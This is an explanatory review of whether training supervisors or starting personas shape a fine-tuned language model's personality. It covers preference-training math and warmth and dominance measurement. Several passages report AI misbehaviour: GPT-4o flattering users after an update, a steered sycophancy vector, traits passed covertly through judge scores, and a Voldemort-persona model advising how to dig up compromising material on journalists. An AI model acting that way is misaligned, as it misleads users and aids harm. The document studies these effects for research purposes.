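# Do Training Supervisors or Initial Personas Determine the Personality of Fine-Tuned Language Models?

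## The question and the training steps behind it

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that already works, usually to make it behave in some desired way. The chatbots that most people use have been fine-tuned, and they come out with a recognisable manner, such as chatty or curt, deferential or bossy. Fine-tuning begins with a starting model, meaning the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) and the personality it shows by default, called its initial persona. The training signal comes from a supervisor, which may be a group of human raters, a second language model, or a program that imitates the raters' verdicts. Either the starting model or the supervisor could account for the final persona, the personality the model shows once training ends.

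Suppose a team trains one copy of a model to be cold, brusque and sparing with sympathy, and another copy to be warm. Both copies then answer the same few thousand questions, and a judge, which is another language model with a warm persona, scores every answer. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The team then removes the judge and talks to both copies to see whether they sound alike.

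The two copies may end up alike because the same judge steers both towards the same manner, and enough training erases their initial difference. On this view, the supervisor determines the personality. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) report a similar result in *Open Character Training*. They trained three open models from different companies on text from a single teacher model, and the average correlation between the models' rankings of about 150 traits rose from 0.44 to 0.87. But all three began as ordinary helpful assistants, so this was a milder test than starting with one cold model and one warm one.

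The cold copy may instead warm up a little and then stop changing, leaving the two copies easy to tell apart. In that case, the starting model determines the final personality. This could happen because the judge can reward only what the model writes, and a model that rarely writes kind sentences gives it few to reward.

The supervisor and the initial persona may also both matter, by amounts that depend on how long training runs, how strongly it penalises change and what passes from supervisor to student. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) comes closest to the judge in the example. In some pairings where judge and student shared an underlying model, the judge passed on traits such as rudeness and harshness through scores alone. Kim and Choi detected no transfer from judges built on other models, but those tests used a different set of traits. Most studies vary either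 the supervisor or the initial persona and hold the other fixed. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains several initial personas under several supervisors and scores every result for warmth and dominance.

Developers choose both a base model and a source of feedback, so they would like to know which one determines the assistant's personality. If the supervisor does, a company can switch to a cheaper base model and preserve the personality by keeping the same judge and instructions. If the base model does, careful feedback comes too late to change the personality, and the company needs to vet the base model before fine-tuning. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o using users' thumbs-up ratings, and the model began to flatter people and encourage bad ideas. Nathan Lambert, a co-author of *Open Character Training*, recounts in *Lecture 13* of a course on post-training that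 the company's tests had missed the problem and that it withdrew the update within days. Training for warmth can also make a model less accurate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that it raised the risk of a wrong answer by about 7.4 percentage points on questions without any emotional context.

### From pretraining to preference training

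A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the tokens before it. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights until it predicts the next token well across a large collection of web pages, books and code. Lambert's *Lecture 1* puts the usual amount at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. The resulting model, called a base model, continues the text it is given. Given the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was", one base model named George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida, as a list in an article might.

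Supervised fine-tuning turns this into something that answers. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to predict those answers token by token. For a prompt $x$ and a demonstration $y$, training minimises

$$-\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to each token. The objective is the same as in pretraining, on a narrower diet. Because the model learns to reproduce the demonstration exactly, it picks up the writer's manner along with the content.

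Often people can tell a good answer from a bad one more easily than they can write the good one, and preference training makes use of this. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model, which gives any answer $y$ a numerical score $r(x,y)$, to agree with them. It treats the chance that answer A beats answer B as $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of two points means about 88%. Reinforcement learning then takes over: the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (classically proximal policy optimization, PPO) shifts the weights towards answers that scored well. The usual aim is to maximise

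$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The subtracted term is the KL penalty. It grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, normally the starting model itself, and $\beta$ sets its strength. A high $\beta$ keeps the model's behavior close to the starting model's by design, so this term is the first place to look for a reason why initial personas might persist.

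Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same target without a separate reward model. It takes a fixed set of pairs, each with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. Let $g(y) = \log\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$ measure how much likelier an answer to the prompt has become since training began. DPO then minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[g(y_w) - g(y_l)]\big).$$

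Relative to the starting model, the trained model should raise the probability of the preferred answer more than that of the rejected one.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, goes back to scoring fresh answers. PPO needs a second network to estimate the model's likely score. GRPO instead has the model write several answers to each prompt and compares them. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If eight answers average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, an answer that scored 7 has an advantage of +1, and training makes every token in it somewhat more likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that many developers who train models to reason now switch the KL penalty off, which removes one safeguard against drifting from the starting model.

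In all of these methods, the verdicts can come from an AI instead of people. Lambert estimates in *Lecture 7* that a human comparison costs between one and ten dollars or more, while an AI comparison costs less than a cent. Lambert also reports a rule of thumb among practitioners that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI data has little noise but more bias. This could matter a good deal for personality, because the preferences of human raters with different temperaments may partly cancel out, while a single biased AI judge applies the same bias to every answer.

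A constitution is a written description of the traits a model should show or the rules it should follow, and it guides AI feedback. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to such principles, then uses the principles to choose between answers. Character training applies the same methods to a model's persona. Amanda Askell of Anthropic has described the company's version, in which the model invents questions relevant to a trait, answers them, and ranks its own answers by how well they fit the trait. Because the starting model both writes and ranks the answers, and only the list of traits comes from outside, one cannot tell from the finished character how much the model and the list each contributed.

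Fine-tuning can also leave the original weights unchanged. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes them and learns a correction to each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a correction of rank 64, the size Maiya and colleagues used, has about half a million trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Removing these corrections, together called an adapter, restores the starting model exactly, but the change isn't necessarily superficial while the adapter is in place. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) classes LoRA applied to all layers as full-model fine-tuning, in contrast with updates to only three neighbouring layers.

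### What reaches the student

Supervisors differ in how much information they send to the student, the model in training. A teacher writes whole answers, and the student learns to reproduce them, including their jokes and hedges. When the teacher is a stronger model, developers call this distillation. Training can involve a teacher even when the method's name suggests that the supervisor only chooses between answers. Maiya and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), but they had a teacher model write every preferred answer with a constitution in its instructions, while the student wrote the rejected answers without one. The student therefore learned to favour the teacher's own prose.

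In a variant called on-policy distillation, the student generates all the text, and the teacher provides feedback in the form of the probability it assigns to each token.

Other supervisors, whether human raters or AI judges, write no text themselves and only pick the better of two answers. If the student wrote both answers and both are cold, the pick can show only which one is less cold.

Reward models and scoring judges provide a single number per answer. GRPO reduces this information further by subtracting the group's average score, so if a warm judge adds two points to every answer, those points have no effect on training. To make the student warmer, the judge has to score warm answers higher than cold ones.

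Kim and Choi tested whether a judge could pass on a trait to small student models that wrote only lists of invented syllables or numbers. They gave the judge a favourite animal, by instruction or by training, and it scored each list by the probability it assigned to that list. After 80 updates, they compared each student with a twin whose judge had a different favourite. In 17 of the 46 combinations they could test, the student's preferences had moved towards its own judge's animal by a statistically reliable margin. The shifts were slight and seldom changed the student's answers when asked. An ordinary judge reads real answers, in which warmth is directly visible, so warmth ought to pass to the student much more easily in the opening example.

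### Where an initial persona comes from

Some of a model's personality dates from pretraining. A model that learns to continue novels, interviews and forum arguments has to learn how many kinds of people talk. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that pretraining teaches a model many characters and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They point out that Claude Sonnet 4.5, when asked why humans crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors", a slip that makes sense if the Assistant draws on human characters. They are unsure how complete this account is. If it is roughly right, training a cold model with a warm judge is easier than it seems, because the model already contains warm characters and training only needs to bring one forward. The mix of text also matters. *Experiences Build Characters* (2026) found that models derived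 from the same base model, Llama-3-8B, developed different, stable personality profiles after exposure to different domains of writing.

Earlier fine-tuning leaves a persona too, and most experiments start from that one. The three models in *Open Character Training* and all five in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* were instruction-tuned releases, which their makers had already trained to be helpful assistants. A researcher who wants a cold starting model usually has to train one of these assistants to be cold. The cold copy in the opening example would therefore have acquired at least two personas in turn, a friendly one and then a cold one, and a warm judge might succeed partly by restoring the earlier friendliness.

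A prompt can also set a persona without training. In *Dynamic Personality Adaptation in Large Language Models via State Machines*, Pielage, Hätscher and colleagues (2026) built a simulated conversation partner for medical teaching. Their system estimates how warm and how dominant each message is and adjusts the character description in the prompt as the conversation proceeds, leaving the weights unchanged. This kind of persona disappears when the prompt is removed, and Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that character trained into the weights holds up better than character set by a prompt. An experiment that makes its starting model cold by prompt alone therefore does not start from cold weights, and it provides little evidence about whether a trained-in persona would survive fine-tuning.

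### Warmth, dominance and the Big Five

The words "warm" and "cold" have fairly exact meanings in psychology. The interpersonal circumplex places a person's manner towards others on a circle with two axes. It grew out of Harry Stack Sullivan's work in the 1940s, and Timothy Leary later made it famous. Warmth runs from cold and distant to friendly and caring, and dominance runs from submissive to assertive and controlling. The axes are at right angles, so in the model a person's warmth implies nothing about their dominance. *Distant and Distressed*, a study of anxiety and depression, divides the circle into four quarters, and a chatbot could reply from any of them to a user who has missed a deadline. "Don't panic, email her now and I'll draft it" is warm and dominant, while "You should have planned better; write to her" is cold and dominant. "I'm so sorry, whatever you think is best" is warm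 and submissive, and "I can't really say" is cold and submissive. Pielage and colleagues give their scoring model "No, you do it like this!" as an example of the top of the dominance scale.

Many psychologists use the closely related terms agency and communion for the same two axes, though these terms are slightly broader. *Self-compassion* describes agency as "getting ahead", which includes power, status and the pursuit of one's own goals, and communion as "getting along", which includes harmony and acting in the interest of others. In an example from *Development and Validation of a Circumplex Measure of the Interpersonal Culture*, people act agentically when they show off their abilities or accomplishments. They act communally when they show that they are kind or trustworthy. A model that boasts of its skill without giving orders would thus count as agentic but only mildly dominant.

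Instead of either pair, many studies of language models report the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. Psychologists derived these traits from the words that languages have for character and from statistical analysis of questionnaires, according to *Self‐Report Questionnaires to Measure Big Five Personality Traits in Children and Adolescents*. Extraversion and agreeableness relate most directly to the circumplex, but neither lines up with an axis. In one of the models that *Bayesian and Maximum-Likelihood Modeling and Higher-Level Scores of Interpersonal Problems* fits to questionnaire data, extraversion has a coefficient of 1.00 on dominance and 0.81 on warmth, while agreeableness has −0.96 on dominance and 0.58 on warmth. So when a study reports that fine-tuning made a model more agreeable, the model has probably become both warmer and more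 submissive. A rise in extraversion is harder to interpret because the trait covers both assertiveness and enthusiasm (*The neuromodulator of exploration*), and a supervisor could have raised either one without the other.

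## Measuring warmth and dominance in a language model

The simplest way to score a model's personality is to give it a questionnaire written for people. Markey and Markey (2009), in *A Brief Assessment of the Interpersonal Circumplex*, present one that covers both axes. It has 32 short statements, such as "Love large parties" and "Think of others first", and respondents mark from 1 to 5 how accurately each one describes them. Four statements belong to each octant, or eighth of the circle. Two sums turn the octant scores into a dominance score $D$ and a warmth score $W$:

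$$D = 0.3\sum_i z_i \sin\theta_i, \qquad W = 0.3\sum_i z_i \cos\theta_i.$$

Here $z_i$ is the score on octant $i$, measured in standard deviations from the sample average, and $\theta_i$ is the octant's angle, with pure warmth at 0° and pure dominance at 90°. Someone who is one standard deviation above average in the gregarious octant, at 45°, and average everywhere else scores 0.21 on both axes. The octant scores are fairly noisy because each uses only four statements, and their average reliability is about 0.64, where 1 is perfect. The two axes are more reliable, at about 0.85, because they combine all 32 answers.

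A language model can fill in this questionnaire within seconds, but the results need careful interpretation. The $z$-scores depend on the comparison group, so researchers have to decide whether "warm" means warmer than people or warmer than other chatbots. Ordinary assistants may also agree with nearly every statement about being kind, which would put their scores too close to the top of the scale to tell them apart. Some statements also assume a body. *Greater Social Interest Between Autistic and Non-autistic Conversation Partners* had people rate their conversation partners on the same questionnaire, and one of its dominance items is "My partner speaks loudly". Still, having an observer fill in the questionnaire after a conversation is a good idea for models too, because it doesn't rely on the model's account of itself.

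### Converting Big Five scores

To compare Big Five results with circumplex scores, one has to convert them. McCrae and Costa (1989), in *The structure of interpersonal traits*, analysed the circumplex self-ratings of 315 adults together with Big Five ratings from the adults themselves, their peers and their spouses. They concluded that extraversion and agreeableness define the circumplex. Either pair of axes is then a rotated version of the other. If extraversion lies at an angle $\alpha$ from dominance, on the warm side, and agreeableness lies at the same angle from warmth, on the submissive side, then

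$$W = A\cos\alpha + E\sin\alpha, \qquad D = E\cos\alpha - A\sin\alpha,$$

where $E$ and $A$ are the standardised scores for extraversion and agreeableness.

Researchers agree on these signs more than on the size of $\alpha$. Markey and Markey cite work, including McCrae and Costa's, that places extraversion in the warm-dominant octant and agreeableness in the warm-submissive one. In Markey and Markey's own data, extraversion fell at 43° and agreeableness at 317°, which makes $\alpha$ about 45°. *On the Relationship Between Circumplexes* (Yik and Russell, 2004) puts extraversion 30° from dominance and agreeableness 17° from warmth, for a smaller average rotation of 23.5°. The coefficients quoted earlier from *Bayesian and Maximum-Likelihood Modeling and Higher-Level Scores of Interpersonal Problems* have the same signs as the results of both studies.

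Suppose that fine-tuning raises a model's extraversion by 0.5 standard deviations and its agreeableness by 1. With $\alpha$ at 23.5°, warmth rises by 0.917 + 0.5 × 0.399, or 1.12, and dominance by 0.5 × 0.917 − 0.399, or 0.06. With $\alpha$ at 45°, warmth rises by 1.06 and dominance falls by 0.35. The choice of angle hardly affects the change in warmth, but it determines whether the model appears more submissive or about the same as before. Dominance figures derived from Big Five scores are therefore unreliable unless the change is large.

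A formula in print has the signs the other way round. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *PsychAdapter*, describe a small add-on that makes a language model write like a person with chosen trait scores. To place text on the circumplex they use

$$E = W\cos\alpha - D\sin\alpha, \qquad A = W\sin\alpha + D\cos\alpha,$$

with $\alpha$ at 22.5°. Here a more dominant person is less extraverted and more agreeable, against all the evidence above. The model in the example would come out 0.73 higher on dominance. The later journal version of *PsychAdapter* prints the same equations. Exchanging the labels $E$ and $A$ gives the standard rotation exactly, so this is probably a slip. It may not have affected the experiment, because Vu and colleagues report that the generated text matched what the theory predicts for each part of the circle. But anyone who copies the formula to convert published scores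 will turn deferential models into bossy ones.

Some questionnaires avoid part of the problem by splitting each trait in two. *Unifying the aspects of the big five, the interpersonal circumplex* starts from the hypothesis that assertiveness, enthusiasm, compassion and politeness correspond to octants of the circle. If that is right, a study that reports assertiveness separately measures dominance better than one that reports only extraversion.

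### Self-description and conduct

All of this assumes that a model's answers about itself are related to how it treats people. *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction* (Rajput, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows that consistent answers do not prove this. The study fine-tuned five models, all small or old by 2026, on about 2,100 essays labeled with their human writers' Big Five traits. Each model then wrote an essay and answered a Big Five questionnaire. Before fine-tuning, the answers varied considerably with the wording of the instructions, and fine-tuning cut that variation by roughly 15% to 33%. Yet the models did not acquire the intended personalities. Counting each trait as high or low gives 32 possible profiles, and no model matched its target on all five traits for more than 3 of them. Guessing would match one on average, and one of the models that matched 3 had not been fine-tuned.

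Matching all five traits is a severe test, however. On single traits the models did about as well as in earlier work, where accuracies of 60% to 80% are common. A model that is right 60% of the time on each trait, with independent errors, would match all five in only 2.5 of 32 cases. The result is therefore compatible with some success on individual traits, and a study of warmth and dominance needs only two. Rajput and colleagues show that a fine-tuned model can give consistent answers that describe the wrong person, but they did not test the models' behaviour outside the questionnaire.

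*Personascope* (2026) gives more direct evidence of a gap. Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave copies of GPT-4.1 the persona of Lord Voldemort through a two-sentence instruction, examples in the prompt or fine-tuning. All the copies gave nearly the same answer when asked who they were. But when asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the copy with examples in its prompt refused, while a fine-tuned copy recommended finding compromising material about them. Across all the combinations of model, persona and method in the study, many models spoke fully as the character but behaved much as they had before. None changed its behaviour substantially without also taking on the identity.

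These scores concern identity and harmful conduct, so they do not measure how far a model's claims about its own warmth differ from its actual warmth. They do suggest that training could change how a starting model describes itself without changing its manner. A researcher relying on a questionnaire would then attribute to the supervisor a change that users never see. The wording of the questions also affects the results. Berczi and colleagues asked a Voldemort model about modern things the character could not have known, and scored how often it explained its knowledge away in character. The rate was 0.94 with leading questions and 0.55 with open ones.

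### Scoring what the model writes

The alternative is to look at the model's ordinary answers, which most researchers have a judge score. Pielage and colleagues, whose medical-teaching system adjusts its own warmth and dominance, use prompts as short as a request for a score from 0 (very submissive) to 10 (very dominant). They scored each axis separately and found that scoring whole messages worked better than scoring sentences. To train small judges, they had GPT-4.1 write example sentences at each level. They noticed that these sentences tended to have an obvious personality, whereas real conversations are full of messages like "Okay", which have hardly any, so they tested the judges on 109 more realistic messages that three human experts had rated. This is one of the few methods that measure dominance directly, and it works on any model that produces text.

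A good language model judge can match human experts when differences in personality are large. Vu and colleagues generated text for low, neutral and high levels of each Big Five trait, with the extremes three standard deviations from the mean. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified the right level 93.5% of the time, compared with 89.2% for two psychologists. With five levels instead of three, Claude's accuracy fell to between 68% and 77%, depending on the prompt and on which model wrote the text. If two personas started far apart and partly converged during fine-tuning, they would end up differing by less than these extremes, so a judge's errors matter most in the cases that could show whether supervisors or initial personas determine personality.

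Maiya and colleagues used a judge less directly to produce the trait rankings described earlier. They gave the model two trait words, told it to choose one to express while answering an ordinary request, and had a judge infer the choice from the answer. From many such choices, they calculated an Elo rating for each word, as is done to rank chess players. This avoids relying on the model to describe itself, but the ratings are relative, so "warm" can fall in the ranking because other words have risen, even if the model is just as warm as before. The model is also told to pick a trait, and its choice may differ from how it behaves without that instruction. The method measures dominance only if the list includes words such as "assertive" or "commanding".

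It is also possible to score text without asking any model for an opinion. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* used a measure called SocioT Warmth to confirm that its training had worked. The measure takes a piece of text $y$ and asks how probable GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, finds it after different openings:

$$\text{warmth}(y) = \log p(y \mid \text{warm opening}) - \log p(y \mid \text{cold opening}).$$

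The warm openings are "My friend said" and the same phrase with "lover", "mentor" or "idol" in place of "friend". The cold openings are "The stranger said" and the same phrase with "enemy", "examiner" or "dictator" in place of "stranger". If the log-probability of a reply is −40 after the friend opening and −42 after the stranger opening, the reply scores 2, which means GPT-2 assigns it about seven times as much probability after the friend opening.

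The measure takes little compute and is repeatable, and GPT-2 was not trained to favor a particular style of assistant. However, the measure cannot easily separate kindness from informality, because friends also use contractions and strangers write formally. In the warmth study, the instructions for producing the warm training text asked for empathy and reassurance but also for contractions and a conversational style, so some of the rise in score may reflect informality. A formal but deeply considerate reply could score as cold. The measure does not cover dominance, though one could apply the same arithmetic to openings such as "The boss said" and "The assistant said" and check the result against human ratings.

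### Reading a trait from the activations

The last instrument looks inside the model. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes how to find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a trait. An automated procedure starts from the trait's name and a short description and writes prompts that draw out the trait and its opposite. The model answers both kinds, and the persona vector is the difference between its activations in the two cases:

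$$v = \bar h_{\text{trait}} - \bar h_{\text{opposite}}.$$

To score a new answer, researchers project its activations $h$ onto the vector $v$. The projection, $h \cdot v / \lVert v \rVert$, measures how far the activations extend in that direction. Researchers can also test whether the vector causally affects the model's behavior by adding it to the activations as the model writes. When Anthropic added the vector for sycophancy, the model began to flatter the user.

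Projection can detect things that a reader of the text would miss, because the trait vector is active before the answer begins. Projection also identified some training examples that a judge had passed. But each model has its own activations, so a projection of 3 in a Llama model doesn't represent the same amount of a trait as a projection of 3 in a Qwen model. Projection is therefore better suited to tracking one model through training than to comparing final personas from different starting models, though fine-tuning could shift the direction that represents the trait even within one model. Anthropic mainly studied evil, sycophancy and hallucination, with further experiments on politeness, apathy, humour and optimism, so someone would have to extract vectors for warmth and dominance and test them by steering.

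### When the evaluator is also the supervisor

The most damaging error in studying this question is to measure the final personas with the same judge that trained them. Suppose the warm judge that trains both the cold copy and the warm copy gives high marks for the phrase "I completely understand how you feel", which human readers find hollow. Both copies learn to use it constantly. The judge might then give both copies 9 out of 10, which would suggest that the starting model had no lasting influence, while human readers might give the cold copy 5 and the warm copy 8. The scores differ because training pushed both copies towards this judge's errors about warmth, not those of other readers. Using the same judge therefore makes the supervisor's influence look larger than it is, and a closely related model may well share enough of the judge's biases to cause the same error.

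The warmth study largely avoided this problem for its main trait because it used GPT-4o to write the warm training text and GPT-2 to measure warmth. However, GPT-4o graded the factual accuracy of the answers, including those from a fine-tuned copy of GPT-4o. The researchers checked a sample of these grades against human annotations.

A study can test for this error by having different judges score the same answers. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did this for personas set by a prompt. It compared answers to the same task with and without an assigned role, such as cardiologist. Its usual judge was a Qwen model that had also written some of the answers. Judges from three other companies scored 200 pairs of that model's answers using the same checklists. The table shows how adding the role changed the scores, which run from 1 to 5.

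| Quality scored | Qwen3.5 (wrote the answers) | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, usable procedure | +0.49 | +0.63 | +0.60 | +0.52 |
| Expert depth | +0.35 | +0.37 | +0.28 | +0.05 |
| Avoiding unsupported specifics | −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.16 | −0.20 |
| Correctness | +0.08 | +0.02 | −0.07 | −0.15 |
| Consistency across turns | +0.11 | +0.12 | −0.45 | −0.40 |

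The first three effects kept their direction under every judge, although the gain in expert depth almost vanished under Claude. The last two changed sign, and Ji and colleagues treat them as specific to their usual judge. A judge's favouritism towards its own answers does not explain these differences very well, because Qwen's scores showed the smallest gain in procedure of the four, and Gemini's scores agreed with Qwen's on correctness and consistency even though Gemini had no part in writing the answers. Judges can evidently differ on the direction of an effect for reasons unrelated to who wrote the text.

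These judges hadn't trained the model and didn't score warmth or dominance, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a supervisor's own scoring would inflate its measured influence. That inflation could be larger, because training selects for answers the supervisor likes. A crossed design would need its own judge swap, with at least one judge unrelated to any of the supervisors.

Human raters can provide an outside check, but they have biases too. In an experiment reported in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), people rated a model's warmth 2.8 points higher when its warmth was raised from the lowest level to the highest. They also rated its warmth 1.1 points higher when its competence was raised from the lowest level to the middle one, controlling for warmth. A supervisor that only made a weak model more capable could therefore appear to have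 made it warmer, so raters should score competence as well as warmth.

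## How a training update combines the starting model with the supervisor's signal

When fine-tuning maximises reward minus a KL penalty, an exact formula gives the best possible model, and therefore its persona, before training begins. The starting model and the supervisor each contribute one term to the formula.

For a single prompt, with the starting model $\pi_0$ as the reference model, the objective given earlier is a sum over the possible replies $y$:

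$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The probabilities $\pi(y)$ must sum to 1. A short proof in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) adds a multiplier $\lambda$ to enforce that sum and sets the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero:

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

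So $\log \pi(y)$ equals $\log \pi_0(y) + r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant that is the same for every reply. Exponentiating gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as Bayes' rule, which combines a prior belief with new evidence. The starting model is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and $\beta$ sets how much the evidence counts. They point out that without the penalty, the best model writes only the highest-scoring reply, regardless of the starting model.

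Now compare a warm reply $w$ with a cold reply $c$. Dividing one probability by the other cancels $Z$, and taking logarithms leaves

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(w)}{\pi^*(c)} = \log\frac{\pi_0(w)}{\pi_0(c)} + \frac{r(w)-r(c)}{\beta}.$$

The quantity on the left is the log-odds of a warm reply. It is 0 when the two replies are equally likely, about 2.2 when the warm one is nine times as likely, and about −2.2 when the cold one is nine times as likely. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) build most of their analysis in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* on this relation. At the optimum, the starting persona's term and the supervisor's term add together. Lowering $\beta$ leaves the starting persona's term unchanged and enlarges the supervisor's term, until the starting persona hardly matters by comparison. If the supervisor gives both replies the same reward, the odds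 stay where they started at any $\beta$ above zero.

Papers define $\beta$ in opposite ways. Here it multiplies the penalty and therefore divides the reward, as in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), so a large $\beta$ keeps the model close to its starting point. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) uses $\exp(\beta \cdot r)$, and *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) puts $1/\beta$ in front of the penalty. In those two papers a large $\beta$ means a weak penalty, so copying a value from one paper into code that uses the opposite convention may turn a gentle update into a drastic one.

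The formula also fits almost any pair of models after the fact, because $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ is a reward that would have turned the starting model $\pi_0$ into the final model $\pi$. Christian and colleagues use this to compare Gemma and Llama models, which were not fine-tuned from one another. The formula can therefore predict a final persona only if the reward is known beforehand.

### Two starting personas and two supervisors

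Suppose a warm starting model gives a warm reply with probability 0.9, and a cold starting model does so with probability 0.1. One supervisor scores warm replies 1 point above cold ones, and another scores them 1 point below. For a reward model trained on comparisons, a 1-point gap means raters picked the higher-scoring reply about 73% of the time, so these preferences are fairly mild. The table gives the probability of a warm reply once training reaches the optimum.

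| Starting model | Supervisor prefers | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm (0.9) | Warm | 0.96 | 0.998 |
| Warm (0.9) | Cold | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| Cold (0.1) | Warm | 0.23 | 0.86 |
| Cold (0.1) | Cold | 0.04 | 0.002 |

At $\beta = 1$, both warm starts stay warm and both cold starts stay cold. The starting log-odds are ±2.20 and the supervisors add ±1, so the starting model accounts for $2.20^2/(2.20^2+1^2)$, or 83%, of the variance in the final log-odds. At $\beta = 0.25$ the supervisors add ±4, so every model ends up warm or cold according to its supervisor, and the starting model's share of the variance falls to 23%. The models and rewards are the same in both settings, so a researcher who ran only one would conclude that either initial personas or supervisors determine the outcome, depending on the choice of $\beta$.

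These shares also depend on whether we calculate them from log-odds or probabilities. With the probabilities in the table, the starting model's share is 93% at $\beta = 1$ and 3% at $\beta = 0.25$.

The cold supervisor's signal outweighs the model's warm start once $\beta$ falls below 1/2.20, or about 0.46. In general, the preference flips where $\beta$ equals the reward gap divided by the gap in starting log-probabilities. GX-Chen and colleagues checked this on a toy problem where the formula predicted a flip at $\beta = 0.132$, and the preference switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

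Developers often train with $\beta$ far below these values. GX-Chen and colleagues call 0.001 common, and at that setting a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about $10^{43}$. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which is about training models to write database queries, compares a run without any penalty to one that lowers $\beta$ from 0.005 to 0.001 and then, from step 80, to zero. Some developers also periodically replace the reference model with the current model, so the penalty no longer measures divergence from the original starting model. An appendix to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that $i$ rounds of this have the same optimum as one round with $\beta$ divided by $i$, if each round converges. After four rounds at $\beta = 1$, the values in the third column of the table would become those in the fourth.

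GRPO complicates the sum by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If warmth is the only thing that separates the scores, a judge that scores warm replies 0.01 points higher moves the model toward warmth as much as one that scores them 1 point higher.

If training reaches the optimum, the formula implies that so small a penalty leaves almost nothing of an initial persona. But there are good reasons why training may not reach it.

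### Training that stops early

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, work out how fast the odds move along the way. They treat the model as choosing directly among a few outcomes. With two kinds of reply, no penalty and a reward gap of $\Delta r$, their equation reduces to

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p}{1-p} = 2p(1-p)\,\Delta r,$$

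where $p$ is the probability of a warm reply and $t$ is training time. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest at even odds and tiny when warm replies are rare, because the model has to write a warm reply before the supervisor can reward it.

With a reward gap of 1, a model that starts with one warm reply in ten takes 6.6 units of training time to reach one in two. A model that starts with one in a hundred takes 54 units, and one that starts with one in a thousand takes 506. If the developers stop after 20 units, the first model gives warm replies about 95% of the time, while the last still gives about one in a thousand. GRPO's division by the standard deviation shortens these times to 2.7 units for the first model and 32 for the last.

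Stopping early protects a starting persona much as a KL penalty does. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) makes the general point that a developer who stops once the model has moved a certain KL distance has imposed an implicit penalty, and that PPO's own objective also restrains each step. The pull of an explicit penalty, by contrast, grows as the log-odds move away from their starting value. In a model of training on unreliable verdicts, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that this pull eventually balances the reward, so even a very small penalty weight $\beta$ keeps the odds from reaching certainty.

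### Replies that the starting model hardly ever writes

When the supervisor scores only a sample of replies, slow progress can stop entirely. If a model gives a warm reply one time in ten, 57% of groups of eight replies will contain at least one warm reply. If it does so one time in a thousand, only 0.8% will, and in the rest the supervisor has only cold replies to compare.

The best measurements of this limit come from mathematics and other reasoning problems, not from manners. Wu and colleagues compared reasoning models with their starting models, giving both up to thousands of attempts at each question. One trained model, ProRL-1.5B-v2, solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that its starting model did solve. Both solved another 2,388. Training could still greatly improve accuracy on problems the starting model could sometimes solve. On hard graph-colouring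 problems, a ProRL model's first attempt was right 96% of the time, compared with 12% for its starting model, but both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports a related bias, in which training mainly reinforced answers the base model was already likely to give, even incorrect ones.

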